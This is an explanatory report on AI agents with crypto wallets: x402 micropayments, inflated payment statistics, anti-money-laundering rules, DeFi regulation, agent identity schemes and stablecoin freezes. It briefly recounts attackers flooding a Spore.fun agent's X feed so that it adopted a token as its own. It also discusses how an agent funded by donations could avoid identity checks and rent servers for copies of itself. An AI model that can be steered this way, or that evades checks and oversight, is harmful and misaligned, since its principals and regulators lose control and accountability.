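Flashbots said the 2025 attacks did not apply to its products and fell within its existing threat model, the list of dangers a system is supposed to resist. Guarded data centres make physical attacks harder, but the public has to trust the data centre's operator, which an enclave was supposed to make unnecessary. Guards also do not help against every attack, because some need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips using software alone.

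The operator hosting the enclave is often the most likely attacker. Zhou and colleagues point out that most attacks on enclaves require administrator access, which the operator already has. They propose that the operator put down a deposit, from which a smart contract would compensate customers for any signatures they had not authorised. To guard against outside attackers, they would split the key among several enclaves and pay a reward for reporting a stolen share.

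In their simplified example, a key has three shares. Each costs a thief $0.80 to steal and sells for $1, so stealing all three earns $0.60. A flat reward of $1.41 for reporting any theft makes it slightly more profitable to stop after the first share and report it, which earns $0.61.

The deposit works less well for an agent that answers to nobody, because it relies on a customer to notice a bad payment and make a claim. If a host tricked such an agent's enclave into paying the host, there might be no one to do so.

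Whoever runs an agent's AI model can also take the agent's money without stealing its key, if the agent's program signs whatever payments the model outputs. They can replace a payment to a supplier with a payment to themselves, and the enclave will sign it. TEE_HEE's developers had to trust OpenRouter to run the model faithfully, because the enclave could not check where an answer came from.

Developers can now close much of this gap by running the model in an enclave too. *πCreds* reports that newer graphics chips support this, and that many language-model tasks slow down only a little. But the model would still read messages from strangers, who could manipulate it. On Spore.fun, attackers filled an agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own.

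## How does an agent pay through x402 and similar protocols?

An agent with a wallet can pay for something online by attaching a signed payment order to an ordinary web request. x402 is an open protocol for doing this. The agent needs USDC and software that can sign with its private key, which can be in an enclave or on a plain server. It doesn't need an account with the seller.

The name x402 comes from HTTP, the system of requests and replies that the web runs on. Each reply has a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. According to Visa, engineers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997. But fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic, and the web came to depend on advertising instead.

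The crypto exchange Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July 2026 that a new x402 Foundation had begun work with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe. The x402 Foundation manages funding and business decisions, while anyone can take part in the technical work, according to the Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation*. It looks after the standard but doesn't process payments, so it can't directly stop one.

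### A $0.01 request, step by step

Suppose an agent needs a market report that costs one cent. Its software first requests the report's web address, as a browser would. The seller's server replies with code 402 and a list of payments the seller would accept. Under *x402 Specification v2*, each entry on that list must include six details:

- the payment scheme, here "exact", which means a fixed price
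- the network, here Base, a low-fee blockchain that Coinbase helped to create
- the amount, here 10,000 units of a millionth of a dollar each, or one cent
- the asset, here the address of the USDC contract
- the seller's wallet address
- the time limit for completing the payment, for example 60 seconds.

The agent can still decline to pay at this point. To accept, its software signs an authorisation containing the agent's address, the seller's address, the amount, a start and end time, and a long random number. It then repeats the request with the authorisation attached.

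The authorisation works rather like a cheque. After the agent signs it, the cent stays in the agent's wallet until the seller cashes it. The signature fixes the amount and the recipient. The USDC contract accepts each random number only once, so the seller can't cash the same authorisation twice. In the specification's example, the authorisation is valid for 65 seconds.

The seller can check the authorisation itself but usually sends it to a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain for the seller. The facilitator checks the signature, the agent's balance, the amount and the times, and compares the details with the seller's terms. It also simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed. If the authorisation fails a check, the server replies with another 402. Otherwise, in the flow that Coinbase's *x402* describes, the server prepares the report but doesn't send it yet.

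Next, the server asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the authorisation to Base, and the USDC contract moves the cent directly from the agent's address to the seller's. The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that helped develop x402. Once the network has confirmed the transfer, the server sends the report and a receipt that identifies the transaction.

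A seller that delivers before settlement to save time runs a small risk, because the agent could spend its last cent elsewhere after the check. If the seller waits for settlement, the agent takes the risk instead. x402 does not confirm that the seller delivered anything, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026), and if the report is worthless, only the seller can send the cent back. Some marketplaces add an escrow contract to reduce the agent's risk. The agent's x402 payment goes into the contract, which pays the seller later in a separate transfer, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

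### Who pays the network fee?

The facilitator pays the fee for using Base, so the agent needs to hold only USDC. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, estimate the total fees for 136.7 million payments on Base at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, is about a tenth of a cent. The fee on the one-cent market report would therefore be between about 10% and 26% of its price. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each payment.

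For payments well below a cent, the network fee could exceed the price. Circle offers a variant in which the agent deposits USDC once and then signs many authorisations. Circle's system settles them in bulk and pays one network fee per batch. Until settlement, the agent's money sits in the deposit instead of in its own wallet.

The protocol also allows a scheme called "upto", in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges according to use, for instance by the amount of text a model generates. It is little used. Ling and colleagues found 11 addresses that advertised it on Base, and together these had earned at most $1,040.63 from all their sales.

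### Who could refuse the cent, and do they know who is paying?

The principal has to act before the agent's software signs a payment. Hodge (2026) notes in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, that no human reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the facilitator's submission, so there is no point at which to hold or confirm it. x402 itself doesn't set a budget. Amazon Web Services, for example, lets developers give each payment session a budget and an expiry time, and its system checks a payment against the budget before signing, EconoTimes reports.

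After that, the seller can refuse to serve an address, and the facilitator can decline to check or submit the payment. The agent can get around either refusal by finding another seller, and the seller can get around the facilitator's refusal by using another facilitator or submitting the payment itself. But most sellers seem to rely on the same few companies. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, and one of them handled 63.5% of the payments. If that company refused to serve an agent, the agent would lose access to many sellers until they switched. Circle could also stop the payment by freezing the agent's or the seller's address.

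None of these parties necessarily knows who is paying, because the authorisation identifies the payer only by a wallet address. A seller can add a sign-in step, perhaps to give regular customers a discount, and x402's notes on version 2 describe sessions that a returning wallet can reuse. Either one shows that the same key is in use again, but not whose key it is. Some public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but Hodge reports that most owners don't and that the declarations are unverified.

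### How do the other protocols compare?

Stripe, a payments company, and Tempo, a blockchain project, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. Like x402, it makes payment part of a web request, but the buyer can pay with a card as well as with crypto, according to Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report from the crypto trading firm Keyrock. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a user sign a mandate authorising an agent's purchase. In card-based checkout, an assistant buys from an ordinary shop with the user's card. OpenAI and Stripe's ACP, for instance, lets a user complete a purchase within a chat.

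| Protocol | What it moves | Does the payer need an account? | Who can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Almost always USDC | No, only a wallet | The seller, the facilitator or Circle |
| MPP | Crypto or card payments | A wallet for crypto, a card account for cards | The seller, and the card issuer if the agent pays by card |
| AP2 | No money, only proof of the user's permission | Whatever the chosen payment method requires | The user, the seller or the payment provider |
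| Card-based checkout | Card payments | A card account | The user, the seller or the card issuer |

These protocols can work together. An agent could use AP2 to show that its user had approved a purchase, then pay through x402. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) describes x402, AP2, ACP and MPP as working at different layers of the payment system, and Harvey also sees them more as parts of a stack than as rivals.

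x402 may not remain a crypto protocol either. Its specification lets a seller quote a price in ordinary currency, and the Linux Foundation says the standard will support cards. A conference presentation, OSS Korea's *x402 Open Payments. Open Governance* (2026), lists cards among the possible networks but cautions that developers have not implemented every combination. If an agent paid by card through x402, the card issuer would regain its power to decline. The agent's money is out of a bank's reach because it is in a self-custodied wallet, and x402 only makes that money easier to spend.

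### Why do the totals disagree?

The firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025, according to Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). Visa and the data firm Artemis arrived at a smaller number, and Keyrock and TRM Labs at larger ones.

| Source | Payments | Value | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
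| Visa and Artemis | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon, to 21 April 2026, without payments identified as tests or self-dealing |
| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón | over 138 million | – | Base only, to the third quarter of 2026 |
| Ling and colleagues | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Base only, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 |
| Keyrock, in Harvey | 176 million | $73 million | x402 payments to date |
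| TRM Labs, in Hodge | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to about September 2026 |

The unfiltered counts roughly agree when they cover the same blockchains. Ling and colleagues also found 49.5 million payments on Solana, worth $9.0 million. Their combined total for Base and Solana is about 186 million payments worth $53 million, close to Hodge's total. Chainalysis's number is lower mainly because it leaves out the other blockchains.

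Visa's total is lower because Artemis stopped counting earlier and removed payments it considered artificial. Its filter still seems to have left many of them in. On Base, Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million payments that went to someone outside the payer's own group of linked wallets. Even if every Solana payment were genuine, the two chains together would have 70 million, and nearly 40 million more would have to come from Polygon to reach Visa's total.

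Keyrock's $73 million is harder to explain, since Hodge found more payments but fewer dollars. Different counting rules can easily produce a gap this large, because nothing on the blockchain labels a payment as x402. An investigator has to look for USDC transfers with the right kind of authorisation, then check whether a known facilitator submitted them. Ling and colleagues found $44.1 million using both tests, but $772 million using only the first. Counting every USDC transfer from the same submitting addresses gave $42.3 billion, most of it unrelated to x402. Bitquery counted transfers of the same form and found $2.6 billion of payments in August 2026 alone. Almost nine-tenths of that went through one contract that moves money between blockchains.

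Keyrock prepared its report with Coinbase, which benefits if x402 looks popular. This is a reason to prefer the lower dollar figures, but it doesn't show that Keyrock's figure is wrong.

Nearly all the money was in USDC. Hodge puts its share at 99.6% of the value, and Harvey at 98.6% of the payments. One reason is that, on Base, the "exact" scheme works only with tokens whose contracts accept signed authorisations of this kind, as USDC's does. Harvey worries that the whole system now depends on one issuer. This also gives that issuer, Circle, power over almost every agent that pays this way.

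### PING and the wallets that paid themselves

A memecoin called PING caused the first surge in x402 payments. In October 2025, people could pay through x402 to have new PING tokens created for them. Ling and colleagues estimate that the launch added about 1.5 million payments a day on Base. October also had more distinct payers than any later month they studied. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, also describes early x402 activity as mostly memecoin launches like PING.

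In the next surge, three wallets began repeatedly paying themselves on 13 November. They made 27.1 million payments before all three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November. Paying itself costs a wallet nothing, because the facilitator covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues point out that there is also something to gain, because public rankings order x402 services by their number of payments and some tokens' promoters cite high volumes.

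Other operators used many wallets. One funded 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address returned 98% of the money to the original funder. The operator spent $6,917 in all, or about one cent for every 46 payments.

Ling and colleagues classify 21% of the payments on Base as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group of wallets. Another 64% took place within groups of wallets that shared a source of funds or a suspicious pattern of addresses. These payments aren't necessarily fake, since a company that provides wallets for its customers' agents might fund them all from one account. The remaining 15% went to recipients outside any group the researchers could identify.

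Genuine trade on Base was therefore between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only payments to services listed in Coinbase's catalogue from payers with no visible link to them. The true amount is probably higher, because some services are not in the catalogue. The upper figure includes every payment not proved fictitious and is still less than half of the headline total.

Artemis estimates that the artificial share of x402 activity has fallen from about 90% in the early days to somewhere in the 20s, according to Four Pillars. Chainalysis also found that the median wait between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, which Grigera Naón takes as a sign that developers now use x402 for everyday work. But an operator who funds hundreds of wallets to inflate a count would also have them spend immediately.

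Growth has been less steady than a running total suggests, since a running total cannot show a decline. About 107 million of the 136.7 million payments on Base were made in November and December 2025. Payments averaged about 145,500 a day from January to June 2026, down from over 2 million a day in November. The drop began when the largest facilitator introduced its fee, although some of the biggest operators also stopped that month. August may have been busier. Bitquery counted about 13 million payments by agents on Base and Polygon that month, worth only $57,000 in total.

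### Does an AI have to be paying?

Nothing in x402 requires the payer to be an AI. The specification lists uses for people, such as buying a single article. A programmer can also write a short script that requests the same page every hour and pays each time, and Hodge notes that this leaves the same record on the blockchain as an agent would. Harvey's statement that agents have settled $73 million therefore assumes that the payers were agents, which the payments alone cannot show.

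Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share. Hodge first removed self-payments, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. A loose test then counted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required the payer to continue this pattern for months, and either to appear in a public registry of agents or to buy from more than one seller.

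By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge acknowledges that these estimates may be too low. An agent that buys the same weather forecast every morning pays the same price each time, so both tests would misclassify it as a script.

Ling and colleagues found that wallets paying for services in Coinbase's catalogue were usually active at particular times of day, while wallets in the suspicious groups paid around the clock. People may have made or started many of the genuine purchases, but an agent that works when its owner is awake would show the same daily pattern.

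### Is crypto better than a central service for small payments?

Allen and colleagues argue that crypto's supporters have shown that agents can pay this way, but not that it works better than a centralised service. They ask supporters to quantify the benefits. But they accept that low fees, usually the first argument supporters make, make crypto promising for agents.

Harvey says a card payment has a fixed fee of about 30 cents, so an agent can't sensibly use a card for a three-cent weather request. Chainalysis found that over 87% of x402 payments were for less than 10 cents, and Harvey puts the median between one cent and 10 cents. Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of nearly 14 cents.

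Crypto is far cheaper than a separate card payment for a single one-cent purchase. The card fee would be thirty times the price. Ling and colleagues estimate the network fee on Base at about a tenth to a quarter of a cent, while Harvey puts it at a hundredth of a cent.

But Harvey overstates the case in calling blockchains "a necessity" for agents, because a seller can let customers buy $10 of credit by card and deduct one cent for each request. The 30-cent card fee is then spread over a thousand requests, at 0.03 cents each. Card companies also take a percentage, but it would have to be about 7% before the total fee per request reached even the lower of Ling and colleagues' two estimates. Circle's batches save money in much the same way, with one deposit and many small deductions.

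Payments above $1 account for 95% of the value transferred through x402, according to Chainalysis figures in crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. A 30-cent fee matters much less for the larger of these payments.

Prepaid credit requires an account with each seller, so an agent that buys once from each of a hundred sellers would need a hundred accounts. x402 has an advantage for such an agent, but few payers seem to use it to buy from many sellers. Ling and colleagues found that 95% of payers on Solana sent at least nine-tenths of their payments to a single recipient. That is weak evidence about what agents need, however, because one funder supplied the first money for 57% of those wallets.

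## Where do identity checks apply to an agent's wallet?

Identity checks apply to an agent's wallet when its money passes through an exchange, a custodian or another regulated firm, because anti-money-laundering law requires businesses that hold, exchange or transfer money for other people to identify their customers. A seller that takes an x402 payment sees a wallet address and usually has no legal duty to find out whose it is. An agent that earns crypto and spends it as crypto may never use a regulated firm.

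### Which businesses have to check their customers?

The international standard is the FATF's Recommendation 15, which has covered crypto since 2018. The FATF can't pass laws itself, so each country has to write its own. The recommendation tells countries to license or register "virtual asset service providers", supervise them and penalise those that break the rules. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) gives the definition. A provider is a person or company that, as a business and on someone else's behalf, does at least one of the following:

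- exchanges crypto for ordinary money
- exchanges one kind of crypto for another
- transfers crypto
- keeps or administers crypto, or the means of controlling it
- provides financial services connected with an issuer's sale of a token.

Most agents' principals are not providers, because they do not act "on someone else's behalf". A company whose agent buys data with the company's own USDC, for example, is a customer. A firm that holds the keys for its customers' agents and signs their payments is probably a provider.

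Companies that only make hardware wallets or supply unhosted ones are not providers either, according to the FATF's March 2026 report on stablecoins. The same report explains that payments between two unhosted wallets are not subject to the checks because the duties generally fall on intermediaries rather than individuals. Financial sanctions are an exception, since a company can break the law by paying a sanctioned supplier even if no exchange takes part.

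When crypto moves between two providers, the FATF's "travel rule" requires the sender's provider to collect details of the sender and the recipient, keep them, and pass them on immediately and securely (FATF, 2026). The recipient's provider then knows who sent the money. If the money goes to an unhosted wallet instead, there is no provider at the other end to receive the details.

The United States drew a similar line earlier, in March 2013, when FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, issued guidance that separated users of virtual currency from exchangers and administrators. A user obtains the currency to buy goods or services. An exchanger trades it for other money as a business, and an administrator issues it and can withdraw it from circulation. Exchangers and administrators generally count as money transmitters, which must register with FinCEN, verify their customers and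 report suspicious activity, but users have none of these duties.

FinCEN applied the distinction to wallets and mixers in May 2019. A mixer pools many people's crypto and pays it out so outsiders can't easily tell whose money went where. Under the 2019 guidance, a person who runs a mixing service is a money transmitter, but one who only supplies mixing software is not. For wallets, much depends on whether a company has total independent control over the customer's money. A company that only adds a second signature to the owner's doesn't have that control, so it isn't a money transmitter. Such a company could block every payment an agent tried to make and still have no duty to find out who owned the agent.

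MiCA, the European Union's main crypto law, began to apply to stablecoin issuers on 30 June 2024 and to exchanges and custodians on 30 December 2024, though countries could give existing firms until 1 July 2026 to get a licence. The EU's travel rule took effect on 30 December 2024 and covers transfers of any amount. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custodied wallet, the provider must also assess whether the customer owns or controls that wallet. From 10 July 2027, another regulation will ban providers from offering anonymous accounts or accounts for coins designed to hide transactions.

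The EU's ownership check does not work very well for an agent's wallet. A customer can often pass it by signing a message with the wallet's private key. If the only copy of the key is in an enclave, the agent's software has to sign. The signature then shows that the customer can get a message signed, but not that they can move the money.

### From dollars to dollars

Suppose a US company wants its agent to buy data-cleaning work from another company's agent. The buyer deposits $5,000 at an exchange, converts it to USDC and withdraws the USDC to a self-custodied wallet that its agent uses. The agent pays 4,000 USDC for the work. The seller then converts the USDC to dollars.

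| Step | Who must identify someone? | What a later investigator can find |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer opens an exchange account and deposits $5,000 | The exchange identifies the buyer, as the buyer's bank did earlier | The name of the company that supplied the dollars |
| The exchange sends 5,000 USDC to the agent's wallet | The exchange records who ordered the transfer. An EU exchange would also check who controls the wallet | A record linking the buyer to the agent's address |
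| The agent pays 4,000 USDC to the seller's agent | Nobody | Two addresses, an amount and a time, on the public ledger |
| The seller sends the USDC to its own exchange | The exchange has already identified the seller. An EU exchange would also check who controls the sending wallet | A record linking the seller to the second agent's address |
| The seller withdraws dollars to its bank | The exchange and the bank both know the seller | The name of the company that received the dollars |

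Only the payment between the agents has no identity check, and it is recorded on a public ledger. An investigator who obtained both exchanges' records could connect the two companies, which would be much harder if one company had paid the other $4,000 in cash.

The records contain less information about the agents. The buyer's exchange knows the company, but it may not know that software will sign the next payment, or which AI model that software uses. If the agent then makes a payment that its principal did not want, the exchange's records will still identify the principal.

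Tracing gets harder as money passes through more unhosted wallets. The ledger records every transfer, but not whether the money changed owners or just moved between one owner's wallets. Launderers take advantage of this, and of brokers who ask few questions. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion and used more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets to launder it, according to the FATF. Such hackers often still need a broker or a peer-to-peer platform to obtain ordinary money, so the checks on exchanges hinder them even when nobody checks the earlier transfers.

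### An agent that never needs dollars

Suppose an agent's wallet starts empty, as Truth Terminal's Solana address did. The agent's software generates a key, strangers send it USDC, and it sells short market reports through x402. It spends the income on computing and data from sellers that accept crypto. No firm holds, exchanges or sends money on the agent's behalf at any of these steps, so no firm has to identify its principal.

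Some of the donors may have passed identity checks at their own exchanges, but those exchanges must rely on the donors to tell them who the money is for. A facilitator that submits the agent's x402 payments never holds the money, but a regulator might still call it a provider because the FATF's definition includes firms that actively facilitate transfers as a business.

Circle doesn't necessarily know the agent either. The FATF distinguishes a stablecoin's primary customers, who buy tokens from the issuer or redeem them with it, from people who get the tokens in later trades. Issuers identify the primary customers and typically redeem tokens only for them. An agent that earned its USDC from its own customers would therefore have to spend it, swap it for another token or find somebody else to buy it. If the agent swapped or sold it through a regulated exchange, the exchange would ask for a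 name.

The agent can avoid a check as long as it can buy everything it needs with crypto. That may be difficult, because many sellers ask for a name or a card at sign-up, even where no anti-money-laundering rule requires it. These sign-up checks also hinder an agent that tries to rent servers for copies of itself. The separate checks at on-ramps and off-ramps may come to offer less protection. In its report on decentralised finance, the FATF warns that, as payment systems change, people may no longer need to exchange their crypto for ordinary money through regulated firms.

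It is hard to tell how common this has become. The March report found cases of criminals who bought prohibited goods with stablecoins without cashing out, but little data on ordinary purchases. It also cites the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the financial system. The board doubts that people use stablecoins much for payments and attributes the coins' growth to crypto trading.

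Governments have not measured it either. In the July survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated payments between unhosted wallets as high risk, but only 31 of 133 said they collected and assessed market data on them. So at least 27 of the 58 gave that rating without saying they had such data. The FATF tried to estimate the volume of these payments but could not reach a definite figure because the data companies' numbers differed too much. A high rating is still reasonable, since no firm has to report a suspicious payment of this kind, but it does not measure how many of the payments are criminal.

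### How many countries enforce the checks?

The traced payment assumes that both exchanges follow the rules. In the July survey, 91 jurisdictions had passed a travel rule law. That is about 44% of the 205 jurisdictions in the FATF's network, if the 58 that didn't reply have no such law, as the FATF assumes. The survey's own figure is 83%, up from 73% in 2025, because it covers only 109 jurisdictions. The FATF did not put the travel rule question to all 147 that answered the survey. Some of the jurisdictions without a law ban crypto businesses, so they don't need one.

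Many governments that have passed a travel rule law have yet to enforce it. Of the 91 jurisdictions, 55 had not yet issued a finding or taken any other supervisory action over the rule. That is 60%, although the survey's summary describes it as "almost half". Governments reported these answers themselves, and the FATF did not verify them. Its formal assessments are less favorable, with only 52 of 149 jurisdictions rated compliant or largely compliant with Recommendation 15.

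The travel rule is more widely adopted where most crypto trading happens. The FATF lists 69 jurisdictions that together account for about 97% of the global crypto market. Of these, 55 report having the rule, and another six ban crypto businesses. A principal who uses a large exchange in one of those 55 should expect identity checks. But some offshore exchanges attract customers by asking for less identification, and others pose as ordinary retail customers to open accounts at regulated exchanges. The regulated exchange may then have identified the offshore firm, or its stand-in, but not the people whose money passes through the account.

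The survey discusses AI agents only as criminals' tools and doesn't consider agents with their own wallets. It warns that agents can look for weaknesses in smart contracts, write code to exploit them and speed up attacks. It also describes thieves who used fake profiles and deepfake video interviews to win people's trust, then stole over $1 million in crypto.

The FATF's advice to exchanges could still affect such an agent. It recommends closer checks on higher-risk unhosted wallets and the use of software that detects suspicious patterns, including rapid transfers. Software designed for human customers might flag an honest agent that makes thousands of tiny payments a day. If an exchange asked about the pattern, somebody would need to answer for the agent. The company that opened the account could do that, but the donation-funded agent might have nobody to explain where its money came from.

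### Who is the operator when an agent runs a service?

An agent could run a business as well as be a customer of one. For example, it could exchange strangers' tokens for different ones and charge a fee. The FATF's list of covered activities includes this kind of exchange, so someone should have to identify the strangers. But the FATF's definition of a covered business includes only people and legal entities, so it doesn't cover an AI agent.

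The FATF faced the same problem with decentralised finance, or DeFi, in which smart contracts do the work of exchanges and lenders. People had about $86.6 billion deposited in DeFi in May 2026, up 85% from three years before. The FATF's standards apply to anyone with "control or sufficient influence" over a DeFi arrangement, but not to the software itself. Signs of such control or influence include profiting from the arrangement or being able to change its settings. The FATF distinguishes three cases on this basis.

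| Who controls the DeFi service? | Do the standards apply? | What would an agent's version look like? |
|---|---|---|
| People whom the authorities can identify | Yes, and the country should always regulate the service | A known company can update the agent's program and receives its fees |
| People whom the authorities cannot identify | Yes, but if they can't enforce the rules, they should treat the service as unregulated in practice | An anonymous developer can update the program |
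| Nobody | No | The program is sealed, nobody can update it, and nobody receives the profits |

Applied to agents, this test would cover more people than a test of who holds the key. When an agent runs in an enclave, its developer may have no access to the key but still have the authority to approve a new version of the program. The developers of Spore.fun built in a kill switch, which is also a form of control. Someone who runs a website where customers use the agent's service could also count as a provider, because the standards cover people who actively facilitate access to the service.

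An agent that truly had no controller would fall outside the standards. The FATF suspects such cases are rare in DeFi, where many services are decentralised in name only. It advises regulated firms that deal with an unregulated service to assess the risks and take precautions, such as running their own checks on the service's users. Developers who give up all control over an agent to prove its independence would also leave regulators with nobody to supervise.

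Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, the definition of a money transmitter can apply to a blockchain program that transmits money, to its owners or operators, or to both. But a program can't hire a compliance officer or go to prison, so in practice FinCEN would also need to find a person to hold responsible.

Regulators rarely find a DeFi service that qualifies as a provider. In the FATF's survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified one on their territory, and 26 had assessed the risks of DeFi. Four required such services to register or get a licence, two had registered or licensed one, and one had taken enforcement action. A press release from FATF (2026) describes those 132 as jurisdictions that have not implemented the standards for DeFi. The survey result is more ambiguous, because a country might have searched carefully and found no qualifying service, or might never have looked.

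At a June 2026 roundtable sponsored by Clifford Chance, lawyers and industry participants disagreed about how new the problem is. One participant thought an agent's identity would ultimately depend on who owns the hardware. That test works for a company that runs an agent on its own servers, but a rented server belongs to a hosting firm that may know nothing about the agent. Others saw little difficulty when a large shop deploys an agent to help its customers, because the shop would be responsible. They also noted that the law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent is a legal person.

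### What the Tornado Cash case settles

US prosecutors have already tried to hold a developer responsible for a service that ran largely by itself. Roman Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a mixer built from smart contracts on Ethereum. A user deposited a fixed amount of crypto and later withdrew the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that did not reveal which deposit was theirs. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the main contracts. Prosecutors argued that the developers still ran Tornado Cash as a business, including the website that most customers used.

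On 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025). Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) concludes that developers and operators of mixers and exchanges should get legal advice on whether they need a licence.

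Despite the name of the offence, the jury didn't decide whether every developer of such software must register and identify its users. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the allegation that Storm had failed to register with FinCEN. They kept the allegation that the business transmitted money he knew came from crime, which the same statute also forbids. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring new charges of this type over truly decentralised software if no third party had custody and control of users' assets.

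Prosecutors told the court that they intended to retry Storm on the two undecided charges and asked for a trial starting around 5 or 12 October 2026, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group. Storm's request for an acquittal was still pending at the time, so his one conviction could still be overturned.

When a developer launches an agent that swaps or mixes strangers' crypto, what the developer knows may matter as much as what they control. Saying that the agent chose its own customers is a weak defence for a developer who keeps running its website and collecting its fees after learning that it is moving stolen money, while one who only published the code is in a much stronger position. Storm's case does not show where a court would draw the line between these two situations.

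### Can an agent show whose it is?

Several projects would let an agent present identification itself. This could bring identity checks to payments that no regulated firm handles, but the projects differ considerably in what they verify.

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. An agent's owner registers it and receives a unique token that points to a description of the agent and how to reach it. Other registries record customers' feedback and the results of checks on the agent's work. A buyer can confirm that it is dealing with the same registered agent as before and read other customers' feedback. But anyone can register an agent, so an entry doesn't prove who the owner is or that the description is true. An owner with many wallets can also leave favourable reviews of their own agent, much as some x402 operators paid themselves. The owner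 can also transfer the token to somebody else, who then gets the agent's good record.

World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises to confirm that each is a unique human. Its AgentKit lets a person link agents to that confirmation, so a website can check that an agent is linked to a real person without learning the person's name. A website that offers free trials can then treat a hundred agents run by one person as a single customer. But this anonymous proof isn't enough for a bank or exchange, which must check a customer's name against sanctions lists. The proof also doesn't show that the person controls the agent's money, because one person could lend or sell a confirmation to another.

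"Know your agent", a phrase modelled on KYC, covers a range of commercial schemes. Typically, a company checks the person or business behind an agent and issues a signed credential, which the agent shows to sellers. This comes closest to an ordinary identity check, since the company has a verified name on file. The credential is only as reliable as the company's checks, and a thief who copies it may be able to use it until the company cancels it. It also doesn't prove that the principal approved a particular purchase. A mandate signed under Google's AP2 is better evidence of that.

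Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable proposed registries of verified agents to keep out bad actors. They expected sellers, rather than consumers or regulators, to decide which agents to accept. This could close part of the gap without a new law, because a seller can refuse an agent that lacks credentials even if the payment is valid. It would also give large sellers and the companies that issue the credentials a lot of power over who can use an agent. Some participants saw a deeper conflict between the privacy that internet users are used to and the identification that banks require.

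The donation-funded agent could get an ERC-8004 entry as soon as it had enough crypto for the network fee. To use AgentKit, it would need a person willing to link it to their iris scan. A "know your agent" credential would require somebody to give their real name and agree to be the agent's principal.

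## Can an agent's crypto be frozen or seized?

Courts and government agencies can often stop an agent from spending USDC, USDT or the money in a custodial wallet, because a company can block the spending. No company can do this with bitcoin or ether in a self-custodied wallet. The authorities can seize those only with the private key or the cooperation of somebody who can make the agent pay.

### How Circle and Tether block an address

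USDC's smart contract contains a table of balances and a list of blocked addresses. An account with the "blocklister" role can add or remove addresses from the list. The contract rejects any transfer whose sender or recipient is on it. Circle can also pause all transfers or replace the contract's code, according to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*.

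An agent whose address is blocked can still sign payments with its private key, but the token's contract will reject them. Sealing the key in an enclave therefore doesn't protect against a freeze. x402 payments also fail, probably before the seller delivers anything, because the facilitator simulates each transfer first.

A block covers one address and one token. If the agent also has ether at that address, it can still spend the ether. If it has more USDC at a second address, Circle has to block that address separately.

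Tether can likewise activate a function in USDT's contract that stops an address from sending tokens, as DL News' *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime* explains. It can also destroy the tokens at a blocked address. More than half of the USDT that Tether froze in 2025 ended this way, according to the law firm EMM Legal in EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*

Circle and Tether differ over who can ask for a freeze. Circle's chief executive said in April 2026 that it would not freeze USDC without a court order, while Tether works more loosely with police forces around the world, according to Spark's *Stablecoin Blacklisting*. In November 2026, Tether announced a task force with the Tron blockchain and Chainalysis. According to 채 (2026), in *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다*, the task force is meant to freeze suspected criminal money on Tron before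 anyone reports it, but it has no verified results yet.

Circle's stricter rule for freezing tokens has let thieves move stolen money. According to ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, New York prosecutors complained to US senators that Circle had refused to freeze tokens without a court order. In April 2026, hackers linked to North Korea stole $285 million from Drift, an exchange on Solana, according to Fortune (2026). CryptoSlate reports that $230 million in stolen USDC was then transferred without Circle blocking it.

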